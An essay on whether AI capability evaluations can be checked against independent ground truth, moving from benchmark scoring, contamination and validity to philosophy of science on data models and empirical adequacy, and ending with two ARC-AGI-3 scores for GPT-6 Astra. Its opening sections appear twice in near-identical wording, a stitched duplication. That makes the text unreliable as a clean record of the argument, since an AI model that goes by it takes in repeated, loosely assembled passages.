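# Whether AI capability evaluations can be checked against independent ground truth

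## What a capability evaluation claims, and what an independent check would be

A capability evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, examine its responses or internal workings, and infer whether it can, for example, write working software or diagnose an illness. Most current evaluations concern large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers use the results to compare models and guide further training. Regulators also use them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

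A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, which may differ from what it did on one test. Evaluators infer a capability from test results rather than observing it directly, so the inference can be wrong. Checking it requires a reference, which is something to compare the result with. A reference counts as ground truth if its correctness does not depend on the evaluation being checked. A laboratory can check its scales by weighing a reference mass, but AI evaluators mostly have no equivalent. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, finds that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology, the science of units, calibration and shared standards.

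### The parts of an evaluation

In an invented example, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, contains 100 requests for short computer functions. One request is for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The benchmark's makers have written a few tests for each request. Each test of the median function supplies a list and specifies the number the function should return. The evaluator sends each request to a model, runs the code it returns, and marks the code correct if it passes every test. The model gets 80 out of 100, and its developer announces that the model can program.

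A capability evaluation's score depends on more than the model. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) identifies the model with a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. This function alone produces no text. Engineers add a tokenizer to cut the input into tokens and a sampling procedure to pick output tokens by their scores. They may also add hidden instructions, content filters, or tools such as a code runner. The evaluator then chooses one of the many prompts that could make the same request. Harding and Sharadin treat all of this as background conditions of the evaluation, not as part of the model.

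The grader is also part of the evaluation, and it can produce misleading results without anyone noticing. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates because a superficial change in how it formatted its code had broken the grading.

Finally, Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a claim from a measurement and an evaluation, though people often conflate the three. If a system answers 15 of 20 olympiad problems correctly, that result is a measurement. An evaluation interprets the measurement in context, for example by concluding that the system is proficient in competition algebra. Saying that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a claim, and it needs far more support than the 15 correct answers provide.

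### Four claims from one score

The 80 out of 100 could support at least four claims, each stronger than the one before, and each needs a different reference.

The most modest claim a capability evaluation makes is that a particular answer is correct. Suppose a model writes a median function that sorts the list and returns the middle element. This works for lists of odd length but is wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the mean of the two middle numbers. If the benchmark includes only odd-length lists, the function passes. An independent check would compare the function with the definition of the median, either by proof or by trying inputs that the tests left out.

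One might next claim that 80% is the accurate score for these 100 tasks. This requires a correct answer key and accurate grading for every task. It also requires repeated runs, because a model that samples its output may get different results on the same task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a 2026 paper on linking test failures to training data, lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of answers as reasons why a single failed item is "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The independent check for this claim is an audit of the marking, which testing on new tasks cannot replace.

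A third claim is that the model would also solve about 80% of unseen tasks of the same kind. The independent check would be a fresh sample of those tasks. Even if the original 100 tasks were a perfect random draw, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. The draw is seldom perfect. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives three statistical conditions: the items should represent the population of tasks, there should be enough of them, and they should be independent of the test-taker. The last condition is hard to meet with language models because their training text may contain the items, a problem known as contamination. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, cite GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school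 word problems. Scores dropped significantly on a new set of similar problems, which they interpret as a likely sign of contamination. Their example of unrepresentative items is a benchmark built from an exam that forbids calculators. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the benchmark cannot predict performance on larger numbers.

The last of the four claims is the one the developer announced, that the model can program. Testing more short functions will not settle this, because programmers also read other people's code, find out what a client wants and keep large systems running. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which infers the hidden factors behind the result. With mazes, the performance report might be that a system solved 70%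 of them, and the capability report that it reliably solves mazes up to a certain size. Adding easy mazes to the test would change the percentage but should not change the size limit. Inferring such a limit requires understanding what makes a task hard and how that difficulty bears on the capability, and for programming nobody has an agreed account of either. The appropriate reference for this claim is disputed.

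### What it is for a model to have a capability

The strongest claim is also the only one that a bad score does not refute. Following Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the distinction with the false-belief test, which examines whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A child may fail because she misunderstands the question. A language model may assign the higher probability to the right completion but be unable to reply in the required format. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or extra training to bring out a model's best performance. Including worked examples in the prompt often raises scores, as does asking the model to reason step by step. Harding and Sharadin take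 such cases to show that performance improved without any change in capability.

A natural definition, which has been called the orthodox one, is that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least some background conditions. Researchers use similar definitions in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training affects reasoning, counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of a correct solution reaches a threshold set to exclude lucky guesses.

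Requiring reliable success excludes luck but not other coincidences. A model that has memorised a solution will reproduce it almost every time. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the reply is correct and repeatable, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their analysis, a model can do something if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing that thing. Roughly, it would reliably succeed if it tried, where "tried" does not imply an inner will.

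One proposed way to find out whether a model tried is a behavioural probe, a test that reveals one disposition or skill by varying the input and watching the output. The output should change when something that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. A model that is adding will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Probes have shown that some correct answers were coincidental. BERT, an early language model, did well on benchmarks of logical inference largely by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples that researchers built to make those rules give wrong answers.

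In the 1960s, Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised a counterexample to analyses of this type. It may be true that a person would succeed if she tried, even though she is unable to try. Harding and Sharadin consider a model so perfectly trained against hate speech that no prompt could get it to attempt any. Intuitively, the training removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest revising the analysis to require that some other action be practically available to the model, and that the model would typically do the thing in question by attempting that action.

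For anyone who wants to check a score, I think the worse difficulty lies elsewhere, in deciding which outputs were attempts at all.

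## What a capability evaluation claims, and what an independent check would be

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, examine its responses or internal workings, and infer whether it can, for example, write working software or diagnose an illness. Most current evaluations concern large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Developers use the results to compare models and guide further training. Regulators also rely on them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

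A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, which may differ from what it did on one test. Evaluators have to infer capabilities from test results, and the inference can be wrong. Checking it requires a reference, meaning something to compare the result with. A reference counts as ground truth if its correctness does not depend on the evaluation being checked. A laboratory can check its scales by weighing a reference mass, but AI evaluators mostly have no equivalent. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the field makes little use of metrology, the science of units, calibration and shared standards.

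### The parts of an evaluation

In an invented example, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, contains 100 requests for short computer functions. One request is for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For each request, the benchmark's makers have written a few tests that pair an input with the expected output. The evaluator sends each request to a model, runs the code it returns, and marks the code correct if it passes every test. The model gets 80 out of 100, and its developer announces that the model can program.

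An evaluation result depends on more than the model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. This function does not produce text by itself. Engineers add a tokenizer to split the input into tokens and a sampling procedure to pick output tokens by their scores. They may also add hidden instructions, content filters, or tools such as a code runner. The evaluator then chooses one of many prompts that could make the same request. Harding and Sharadin treat all of this as background conditions of the evaluation, not as part of the model.

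Grading errors can also make results misleading. In one case, GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates because a superficial change in how it formatted its code had broken the grading.

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish between measurements, evaluations and claims, which people often confuse. For example, a system's score of 15 out of 20 on olympiad problems is a measurement. Concluding from that score that the system is proficient in competition algebra is an evaluation, which interprets the measurement in context. Saying that the system has human-like mathematical reasoning is a claim, and it needs far more support than 15 correct answers give.

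### Four claims from one score

People could use the 80 out of 100 to support at least four claims of rising strength, and each needs a different reference.

The most modest claim a capability evaluation makes is that a particular answer is correct. Suppose a model writes a median function that sorts the list and returns the middle element. This works for lists of odd length but fails for lists of even length, where the median is the mean of the two middle numbers. If the benchmark tests only odd-length lists, the function passes. It should be checked against the definition of the median, either by proof or by trying inputs that the tests left out.

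A stronger claim is that 80% is the accurate score for these 100 tasks. This requires a sound answer key, a sound grader and repeated runs, since a model that samples its output may get different results on the same task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of answers as reasons not to read a single failed item as a lack of capability. The independent check for this claim is an audit of how these tasks were marked, which adding new tasks cannot replace.

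The next claim, that the model would solve about 80% of unseen tasks of the same kind, can be checked against a fresh sample of tasks. Even if the original 100 tasks were a perfect random draw, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%. In practice, the draw is seldom perfect. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives three statistical conditions: the items should represent the population of tasks, there should be enough of them, and they should be independent of the test-taker. Language models may not meet the third condition because their training text may contain the items, which researchers call contamination. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, note that scores on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school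 word problems, dropped significantly when researchers substituted new problems of a similar kind. They also show how items can be unrepresentative: examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses their questions cannot predict performance on larger numbers.

The developer announced that the model can program. Testing it on more short functions will not settle this, because programmers also read other people's code, find out what a client wants and keep large systems running. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which infers the hidden factors behind the result. With mazes, the performance report might be that a system solved 70% of them, and the capability report that it reliably solves mazes up to a certain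 size. Adding easy mazes to the test changes the percentage but should not change the size limit. To infer such a limit, however, one must already understand what makes a task hard and how difficulty affects performance, which is much less obvious for programming than for mazes. People disagree about what a capability claim should be checked against.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

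A bad score also does not refute a capability claim. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the false-belief test, which examines whether someone grasps that another person can believe something untrue. A child may fail because she misunderstands the question. A language model may be unable to reply in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions. Evaluators therefore use prompting, tools or extra training to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Worked examples in the prompt often raise scores, as do requests to reason step by step. Harding and Sharadin take such cases to show that the performance changed but the capability did not.

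This leads naturally to what they call the orthodox definition, that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Working researchers use similar definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training affects reasoning, counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of a correct solution reaches a threshold set to exclude lucky guesses.

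Requiring reliable success rules out luck, but not other coincidences. A model that has memorised a solution may reproduce it almost every time. Or suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model will give the correct answer every time, but that is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their analysis, a model can do a thing if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing that thing. Roughly, it would reliably succeed if it tried, though they don't use "tried" to imply an inner will.

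One proposed way to find out whether a model tried is a behavioural probe, a test that reveals one disposition or skill by varying the input and watching the output. The output should change when something that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. A model that is adding will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Probes have shown that some correct answers were coincidental. BERT, an early language model, did well on benchmarks of logical inference largely by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers built examples on which those rules gave wrong answers.

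In the 1960s, Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised a counterexample to analyses of this type, in which a person would succeed if she tried but is unable to try. Harding and Sharadin apply it to a model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt could get it to attempt any. The training seems to have removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To handle such cases, they require that some other action be practically available to the model, and that by attempting that action it would typically do the thing in question.

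The main difficulty in checking a score is deciding which outputs were attempts. If the evaluator of the coding benchmark discards 15 of the 20 failures as non-attempts, the model succeeded on 80 of 85 tasks, or 94%; if she discards none, the figure stays at 80%. Harding and Sharadin want her to fix the test for trying in advance and to be wary when few attempts remain, but they concede that behaviour alone can never settle the question. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. So they also look to interpretability readouts, which are claims about what a model represents or computes that researchers draw from its internal activations or weights. Their analysis clarifies what a capability claim means, but it also requires a judgement about whether the model was trying, which has to be checked against a reference of its own.

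### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced much the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A construct is an attribute that a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning or programming ability. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that attribute. Content validity is the degree to which the test covers it. For example, a test made up of 100 short functions leaves out most of programming. External validity is the degree to which a result carries over to other settings and subjects. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test. We would learn very little about the dog from that score, even if the test works well for people.

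Criterion validity is agreement between test scores and an outcome measured in another way. For a medical benchmark, *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the model's diagnostic accuracy on real patient cases as the outcome. For the coding benchmark, it might be whether software the model wrote kept working for its users. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of different constructs.

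Papers use the term "concurrent validity" differently. Freiesleben applies it to agreement between two benchmarks for the same task, while Alaa and colleagues treat it as a form of criterion validity. The label matters less than whether a benchmark is compared with something other than another test. Two coding benchmarks may agree because both measure programming, or because both reward skill at the same short exercises.

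### Independent of what?

An independent check of a capability evaluation can mean several things. It might use tasks that differ in source and format from the original ones, or a different method, such as observing software in use instead of testing it. It might be done by people with no stake in the result, or use material that had no influence on the model's training.

If an outside institute reruns the coding benchmark, or writes another hundred short functions with similar tests, little changes except who runs the evaluation. This still guards against a developer who reports only the best of many runs. But if scores on short functions overstate programming ability, they do so no matter who does the scoring, and if the developer trained the model on thousands of such exercises, the institute's score will be inflated too. Keeping the new items secret does not fully solve this. As Bean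 and colleagues observe, developers who keep working to improve on a popular benchmark end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular, even if no answers leak.

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses reference answers written by language models, and neither of its two defenses against the charge of circularity is convincing. The first is that errors in the answers affect all models equally and so leave the rankings intact. But a model that shares the mistakes of the one that wrote the answers gains marks from them, so the errors need not affect all models equally. The second is that strong models would answer correctly and lose marks where the reference is wrong. Leading models scored 3.0 or lower on only 1.7% of items, which the paper takes as an upper bound on systematic error. But where the leading models all share the reference's mistake, they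 score well and the error goes undetected. The paper expects later work to add expert checks against engineering codes and standards, which would involve a different method as well as different people.

### The regress

Validating one benchmark against another is circular in the same way, on a larger scale. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for grading question-and-answer benchmarks, includes a convergent-validity criterion under which results should align with "other accepted measures" of the same knowledge and skills. Salaudeen and colleagues define criterion validity as correlation with "a known validated standard", and they use a set of commonsense reasoning benchmarks as their example of an external criterion for reasoning. *BenchBrowser* (2026) is a tool that retrieves individual items from many benchmarks so that users can see what each one covers. It exposes gaps and disagreements, but its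 evidence also comes from benchmarks.

Suppose benchmark A is trusted because it agrees with benchmark B, and B because it agrees with C. The chain can end at a test that nobody validated, loop back to A, or reach something that is not a benchmark. Only in the last case can it end in ground truth. Agreement among many imperfect tests is still some evidence that they are accurate, since unrelated errors would rarely produce it. But the errors of benchmarks are often related, because their makers copy from one another.

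Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark, and found that 42.6% of these benchmarks reused data from existing ones. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. On a sample of 50 articles, the model's decisions matched human labels with an F1 score, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, of 84%. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then settled on the final 445 and answered the same list of questions about each.

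Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, though the reviewers were generous about what counted. An article could qualify because its authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. These shares are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them read (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential. Still, the pattern among the articles it covers fits the regress. Of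 these articles, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena and 31.2% with a more realistic setting, while fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

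## Fitting a phenomenon and fitting a record of it

Checking benchmarks against other benchmarks raises a general problem that philosophers of science have debated. Scientists test a theory against measurements and check those measurements against further measurements, so it is not obvious when anyone compares the theory with the world. The debate centers on the difference between a phenomenon, which is a stable feature of the world, and data, which are the records from which people infer it.

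### How scientists infer a melting point

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) uses the melting point of lead to explain the difference between a phenomenon and data. An experimenter can measure the melting point by putting finely powdered lead in a thin tube, attaching a temperature sensor to the outside, and taking a reading when the tube changes colour. The sensor is never at exactly the temperature of the lead, and the observer cannot tell precisely when melting begins, so repeated readings vary even when the equipment works properly. These readings are the data. The experimenter uses their mean to estimate the true melting point, which is reasonable if the small causes of error act independently, are roughly equal in size, push readings up as often as down, and add together. She might then report 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees Celsius, which need not match any of her readings.

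A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why one reading was 327.8, which also depended on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and how someone read it. Bogen and Woodward conclude that theories typically predict and explain phenomena, while data serve as evidence that the phenomena exist. *The interplay of data models and theories in machine learning* (2025) disputes this on the grounds that scientists who use machine learning routinely build models from data and use them to predict more data, and sometimes use the models as theories. Even so, someone who could predict the next thermometer reading might not know how much of it was due to the lead and how much to the thermometer.

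Bogen and Woodward expect a phenomenon to be stable and detectable by different procedures that yield different kinds of data. In 1973, for example, physicists at two laboratories detected weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between subatomic particles. At CERN, they took about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks in a bubble chamber and counted roughly 100 as evidence. At NAL, an American laboratory, they used electronic detectors, and in one crucial set of runs they counted 8 of about 330 records. A fault in developing the photographs could not have affected the electronic detectors, so the agreement was good evidence of a real effect. If an alleged phenomenon appears in only one specialised body of data, or if its characteristics vary greatly with the procedure, Bogen and Woodward would suspect an artifact, an effect of the procedure itself.

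One of their examples resembles the testing of AI models. Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber each studied people with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain, using tasks such as sorting cards and searching a visual scene. Milner concluded that the damage impaired the ability to give up a failing strategy and devise a new one. Teuber thought it impaired a type of coordination between movement and the senses. The patients' scores also depended on how cooperative they were and who gave the tests. Neither researcher could infer the function of the frontal lobes directly from the scores, and both expected that function to affect a wide range of everyday behaviour, where others could look for it.

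### Models of the data

Scientists seldom compare a theory with raw data. They usually compare it with a data model, which is a cleaned and summarised form of the data such as a mean, a curve or a score. *Models of Data* (Suppes, 1962) shows how much this involves, using a simple learning experiment. On each trial, a subject presses one of two keys, and then a light comes on above one of them to reinforce the choice of that key. Let p be the probability that she presses the left key. According to the theory, p becomes (1 − θ)p + θ after the left light comes on and (1 − θ)p after the right light, where θ is between 0 and 1 and measures how fast she learns. If p is 0.5 and θ is 0.1, p rises to 0.55 after the left light or falls to 0.45 after the right.

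Nobody can compare this theory with an experiment directly, because it concerns infinite sequences of trials, whereas an experiment might have 600, and because an experimenter cannot observe θ. She records only the key and the light on each trial, then tests whether this record is an acceptable model of the data. If she planned for the left light to follow the left key 60% of the time, Suppes would have her check whether the actual frequency was about 60% for every subject, constant over the trials, and independent of earlier events. Some experimenters violated independence by arranging for exactly 6 of every 10 presses of the left key to bring on the left light. The average was right, but chance would produce exactly 6 in a block of 10 only about a quarter of the time, and in ten consecutive blocks about once in a million.

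None of these checks involves the theory of learning, so whether a record is an acceptable data model does not depend on whether it fits the theory. This gives the record some independence as a reference. However, the checks detect only the faults that someone thought to look for. Suppes imagines a sceptical experimenter who knows that the tests catch dependence on the last four trials and so plants a pattern that reaches back five trials. Experimenters also rely on common sense to control many conditions that never enter the data model, such as loud noises and bad smells.

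### What empirical adequacy requires

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an influential account of what it means for a theory to fit the phenomena. He defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that a scientist can accept a theory without believing its claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. By his definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a theory is empirically adequate if at least one of its models contains empirical substructures to which all the appearances are isomorphic.

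In this definition, a model is one way the world could be according to the theory. In Newtonian mechanics, a model contains bodies with masses and positions, and the forces that act on them. The empirical substructures are the parts of the model that stand for what people can observe. Appearances are the structures that people describe in reports of experiments and measurements, such as a table of a planet's positions as seen from Earth. Two structures are isomorphic if their elements can be paired one to one in a way that preserves the relations between them. So if an astronomer recorded the planet at three points in a certain order, the matching points in the model must come in the same order. Nobody can observe the planet's true motion, but Newton's models represent its apparent motion as the difference between its true motion and the Earth's. The theory is empirically adequate if a single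 model contains matches for all the appearances.

Van Fraassen used "all" to mean every actual observable phenomenon in the history of the universe, including those that nobody will ever observe. One of his examples is a colony of bacteria growing in Antarctica over 12 hours, several million years before people existed. The colony had some number of bacteria at each moment, and those numbers either match a model of the theory or don't, though no one can find out which.

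Jamin Asay and S. Seth Bordner (2015) describe a weaker standard, manifest adequacy, under which a theory has to fit only what people observe, past, present or future. Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, prefers this standard because scientists can work towards it by making their theories fit more observations, whereas nothing they do will bring their theories closer to fitting events they will never observe. The main objection comes from Gideon Rosen. In his example, an archaeologist's theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far, and only one unexcavated site may contain more. If manifest adequacy were the primary aim of science, she should destroy the site, because her theory would then fit every urn that anyone ever observes. Hricko answers that science has many aims and none of them is primary, so the aim of making new observations still counts against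 destroying the site. Similarly, if a correct capability claim were defined as one that fits all the tests anyone happens to run, a developer could guarantee that a claim was correct by ending testing after a good result, which is a reason to reject that definition.

### The loss of reality objection

Van Fraassen's definition requires appearances to match parts of a model, but in 1980 he did not distinguish carefully between appearances and the phenomena themselves. In *Representation*, van Fraassen (2006) admitted that he had assumed without question that concrete things can be isomorphic to abstract ones. This assumption is a problem because a mapping needs a set of elements at each end, and while the points in a mathematical model form a set, a thunderstorm or a herd of deer is a physical thing.

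A realist, who holds that theories can describe the world as it is apart from anyone's description, may reply that the herd has parts that stand in relations, and that someone can collect these into a mathematical structure and map it onto the model. But a biologist could divide the herd in many ways, such as by individual deer, family group or age class, and her choice already represents the herd in a certain way. She would then be comparing the theory with her representation.

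The realist may insist that nature has its own divisions and that only one way of dividing it matches them. Van Fraassen rejects this as an empty postulate, because the word "natural" gets its meaning here only from its role in completing the realist's answer.

Experiments seem to support the worry. When physicists send light through two slits, they can divide the screen behind the slits into small areas and record the share of hits in each one, with both slits open and then with each slit open alone. They smooth the three sets of frequencies into three probability distributions, which make up the data model. A theory that treats the two-slit pattern as a mixture of the single-slit patterns does not fit the data model, but a different probability model does. Physicists compare both with the data model, not with light itself. The smoothing is also a hypothesis, since later hits might not follow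 the curves.

This leads to what van Fraassen, in *Scientific Representation* (2008), called the loss of reality objection. Only mathematical structures can match one another in the required sense, so scientists match a theory with a data model, which is a product of their own choices. A match shows that the theory fits a description of the phenomenon, but leaves open whether it fits the phenomenon itself. Van Fraassen thought any empiricist account of science had to answer this objection.

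Van Fraassen's answer depends on who is speaking. Suppose a researcher graphs the growth of the deer population in Princeton and finds that a theory fits the graph. A critic asks whether the theory fits the actual growth. Van Fraassen grants that these are different claims, since the graph could be wrong. But if the researcher offers the graph as her account of how the population grew, she cannot accept that the theory fits the graph while doubting that it fits the actual growth. She would in effect be saying that the population grew in a certain way but that, for all she knows, it did not. This resembles the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Van Fraassen calls the equivalence of the researcher's two claims a pragmatic tautology, a statement that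 could have been false but that a person in her position cannot deny.

In his reply, van Fraassen explains why the data model is not just one more abstract structure standing between theory and world. A curve becomes a record of deer rather than of bacteria when somebody uses it that way, not because of its shape. However, the reply gives no reason to think that the graph is accurate, and he did not intend it to. He warns that treating Moore's paradox as a logical contradiction would turn a person's belief that it is raining into proof that it is. The critic may only want to know whether the researcher counted the deer properly, which the pragmatic tautology does not establish.

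### Using a record without believing it

Nguyen (2016), in *On the pragmatic equivalence between representing data and phenomena*, argues that the reply fails even for the researcher herself. He reconstructs the reply in three steps. To predict anything about the herd with a theoretical model, she must place the actual herd among the possibilities the model allows. She does this by entering her data, and so she represents the herd as having, say, a certain size. Representing it that way commits her to believing that it has that size.

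Nguyen denies the last step. An artist who draws Margaret Thatcher with horns and a tail represents her as draconian, but he may have taken the commission for the money without believing that she is. Climate scientists can run models on RCP2.6, an emissions scenario that assumes steep cuts in greenhouse gases, and derive predictions from it whether or not they believe the cuts will happen. Likewise, a researcher can use a graph to represent a herd while doubting that the graph is accurate.

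The argument could instead start from a researcher who takes her graph to be accurate. Nguyen finds it plausible that she could not then separate the claim that a theory fits the graph from the claim that it fits the phenomenon, but she can use a model without taking the graph to be accurate. This seems right, and it means van Fraassen's reply shows only that it is inconsistent to trust a record, accept that a theory fits it, and deny that the theory fits the phenomenon. Whether she should trust the record is a separate question. Nguyen allows that a match between a theory and data can be evidence about the phenomenon, but he rejects the view that theories represent only data, because a model of the deer population would then be about a graph.

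Ghins (2011), in *Scientific Representation and Realism*, offers a realist alternative that does not require nature to have built-in divisions. He agrees that nobody can assert that a theory fits a phenomenon as she represents it and deny that it fits the phenomenon. But he thinks this concerns the relation between the theory and the data model, and leaves out the relation between the data model and the concrete thing. For Ghins, true judgements connect the data model to the thing. If someone judges that a desk has four sides, or that its surface measures 2.11 square metres, and the judgement is true, then the desk has that property, whoever is speaking. She could have recorded the desk's colour or hardness instead, but choosing what to record does not make any of these judgements true.

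On Ghins's view, when a record is wrong, someone has made a false judgement about a real thing. This view alone is not enough to identify the false judgements, so he relies on independent measurements that agree. For example, scientists have good reason to believe that a planet or a rolling ball has a certain mass because several separate procedures agree for a wide variety of objects. He also trusts measurements of things nobody can see, such as electrons, if the methods have proved reliable on observable objects, resemble methods that have, or rest on established theories. This is close to Bogen and Woodward's test for a phenomenon. Relying on agreement also requires some prior reason to think that the procedures measure the same thing, which even the makers of early thermometers had difficulty establishing.

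### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

This section applies these philosophers' distinctions to tests of AI models, which they were not writing about. Transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test, are data. A score is a data model because it condenses the transcripts into one number. A capability is a candidate phenomenon in Bogen and Woodward's sense. (Van Fraassen reserves "phenomenon" for things that people can observe.) The capability is only a candidate because evaluators can compute a score whether or not any stable feature of the AI model produces it.

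Even empirical adequacy would be too weak a standard for a capability claim, because such a claim concerns what a model would do under suitable conditions, including in runs nobody will ever carry out. Modal empirical adequacy, which Hricko mentions but does not adopt, is a closer standard because it requires a theory to fit possible phenomena as well as actual ones.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games in which the model has to explore, infer the rules and goals, and plan its actions without instructions. The foundation ran the model in two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test and control what it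 retains between requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds a result for the adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

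| Harness | What the model keeps | Reasoning effort | Score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to keep | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Hidden reasoning and compacted conversation | High | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Hidden reasoning and compacted conversation | None | 96.7% | Not given |

The scores could reflect one ability that the Standard harness partly conceals. Under the definition of a capability as reliable success under some set of background conditions, 99.9% would be the better estimate of that ability, and 62.7% would reflect a failure to elicit it. The efficiency figures also fit this interpretation. The Next Web reports that on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast, as one would expect if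 Astra had to reconstruct earlier reasoning in the Standard harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed a similar effect when OpenAI tested it with retained reasoning and compaction (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six with the two settings enabled. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, whereas ARC Prize produced both of Astra's scores. Still, a gain in two different models suggests that what a model can retain makes a real difference to its performance in these games.

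Alternatively, the scores may describe two different systems, one that works from notes and one that keeps its hidden reasoning. Ghins points out that a moving body has different velocities in different frames of reference, yet it is true or false that it has a given velocity in a given frame. Similarly, both of Astra's scores could be correct for their harnesses. However, evaluators have no rule for converting scores between harnesses like the one physicists use to convert velocities between frames. Multiplying by a constant will not work, because retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's scores, and tripling 62.7% would give more than 100%.

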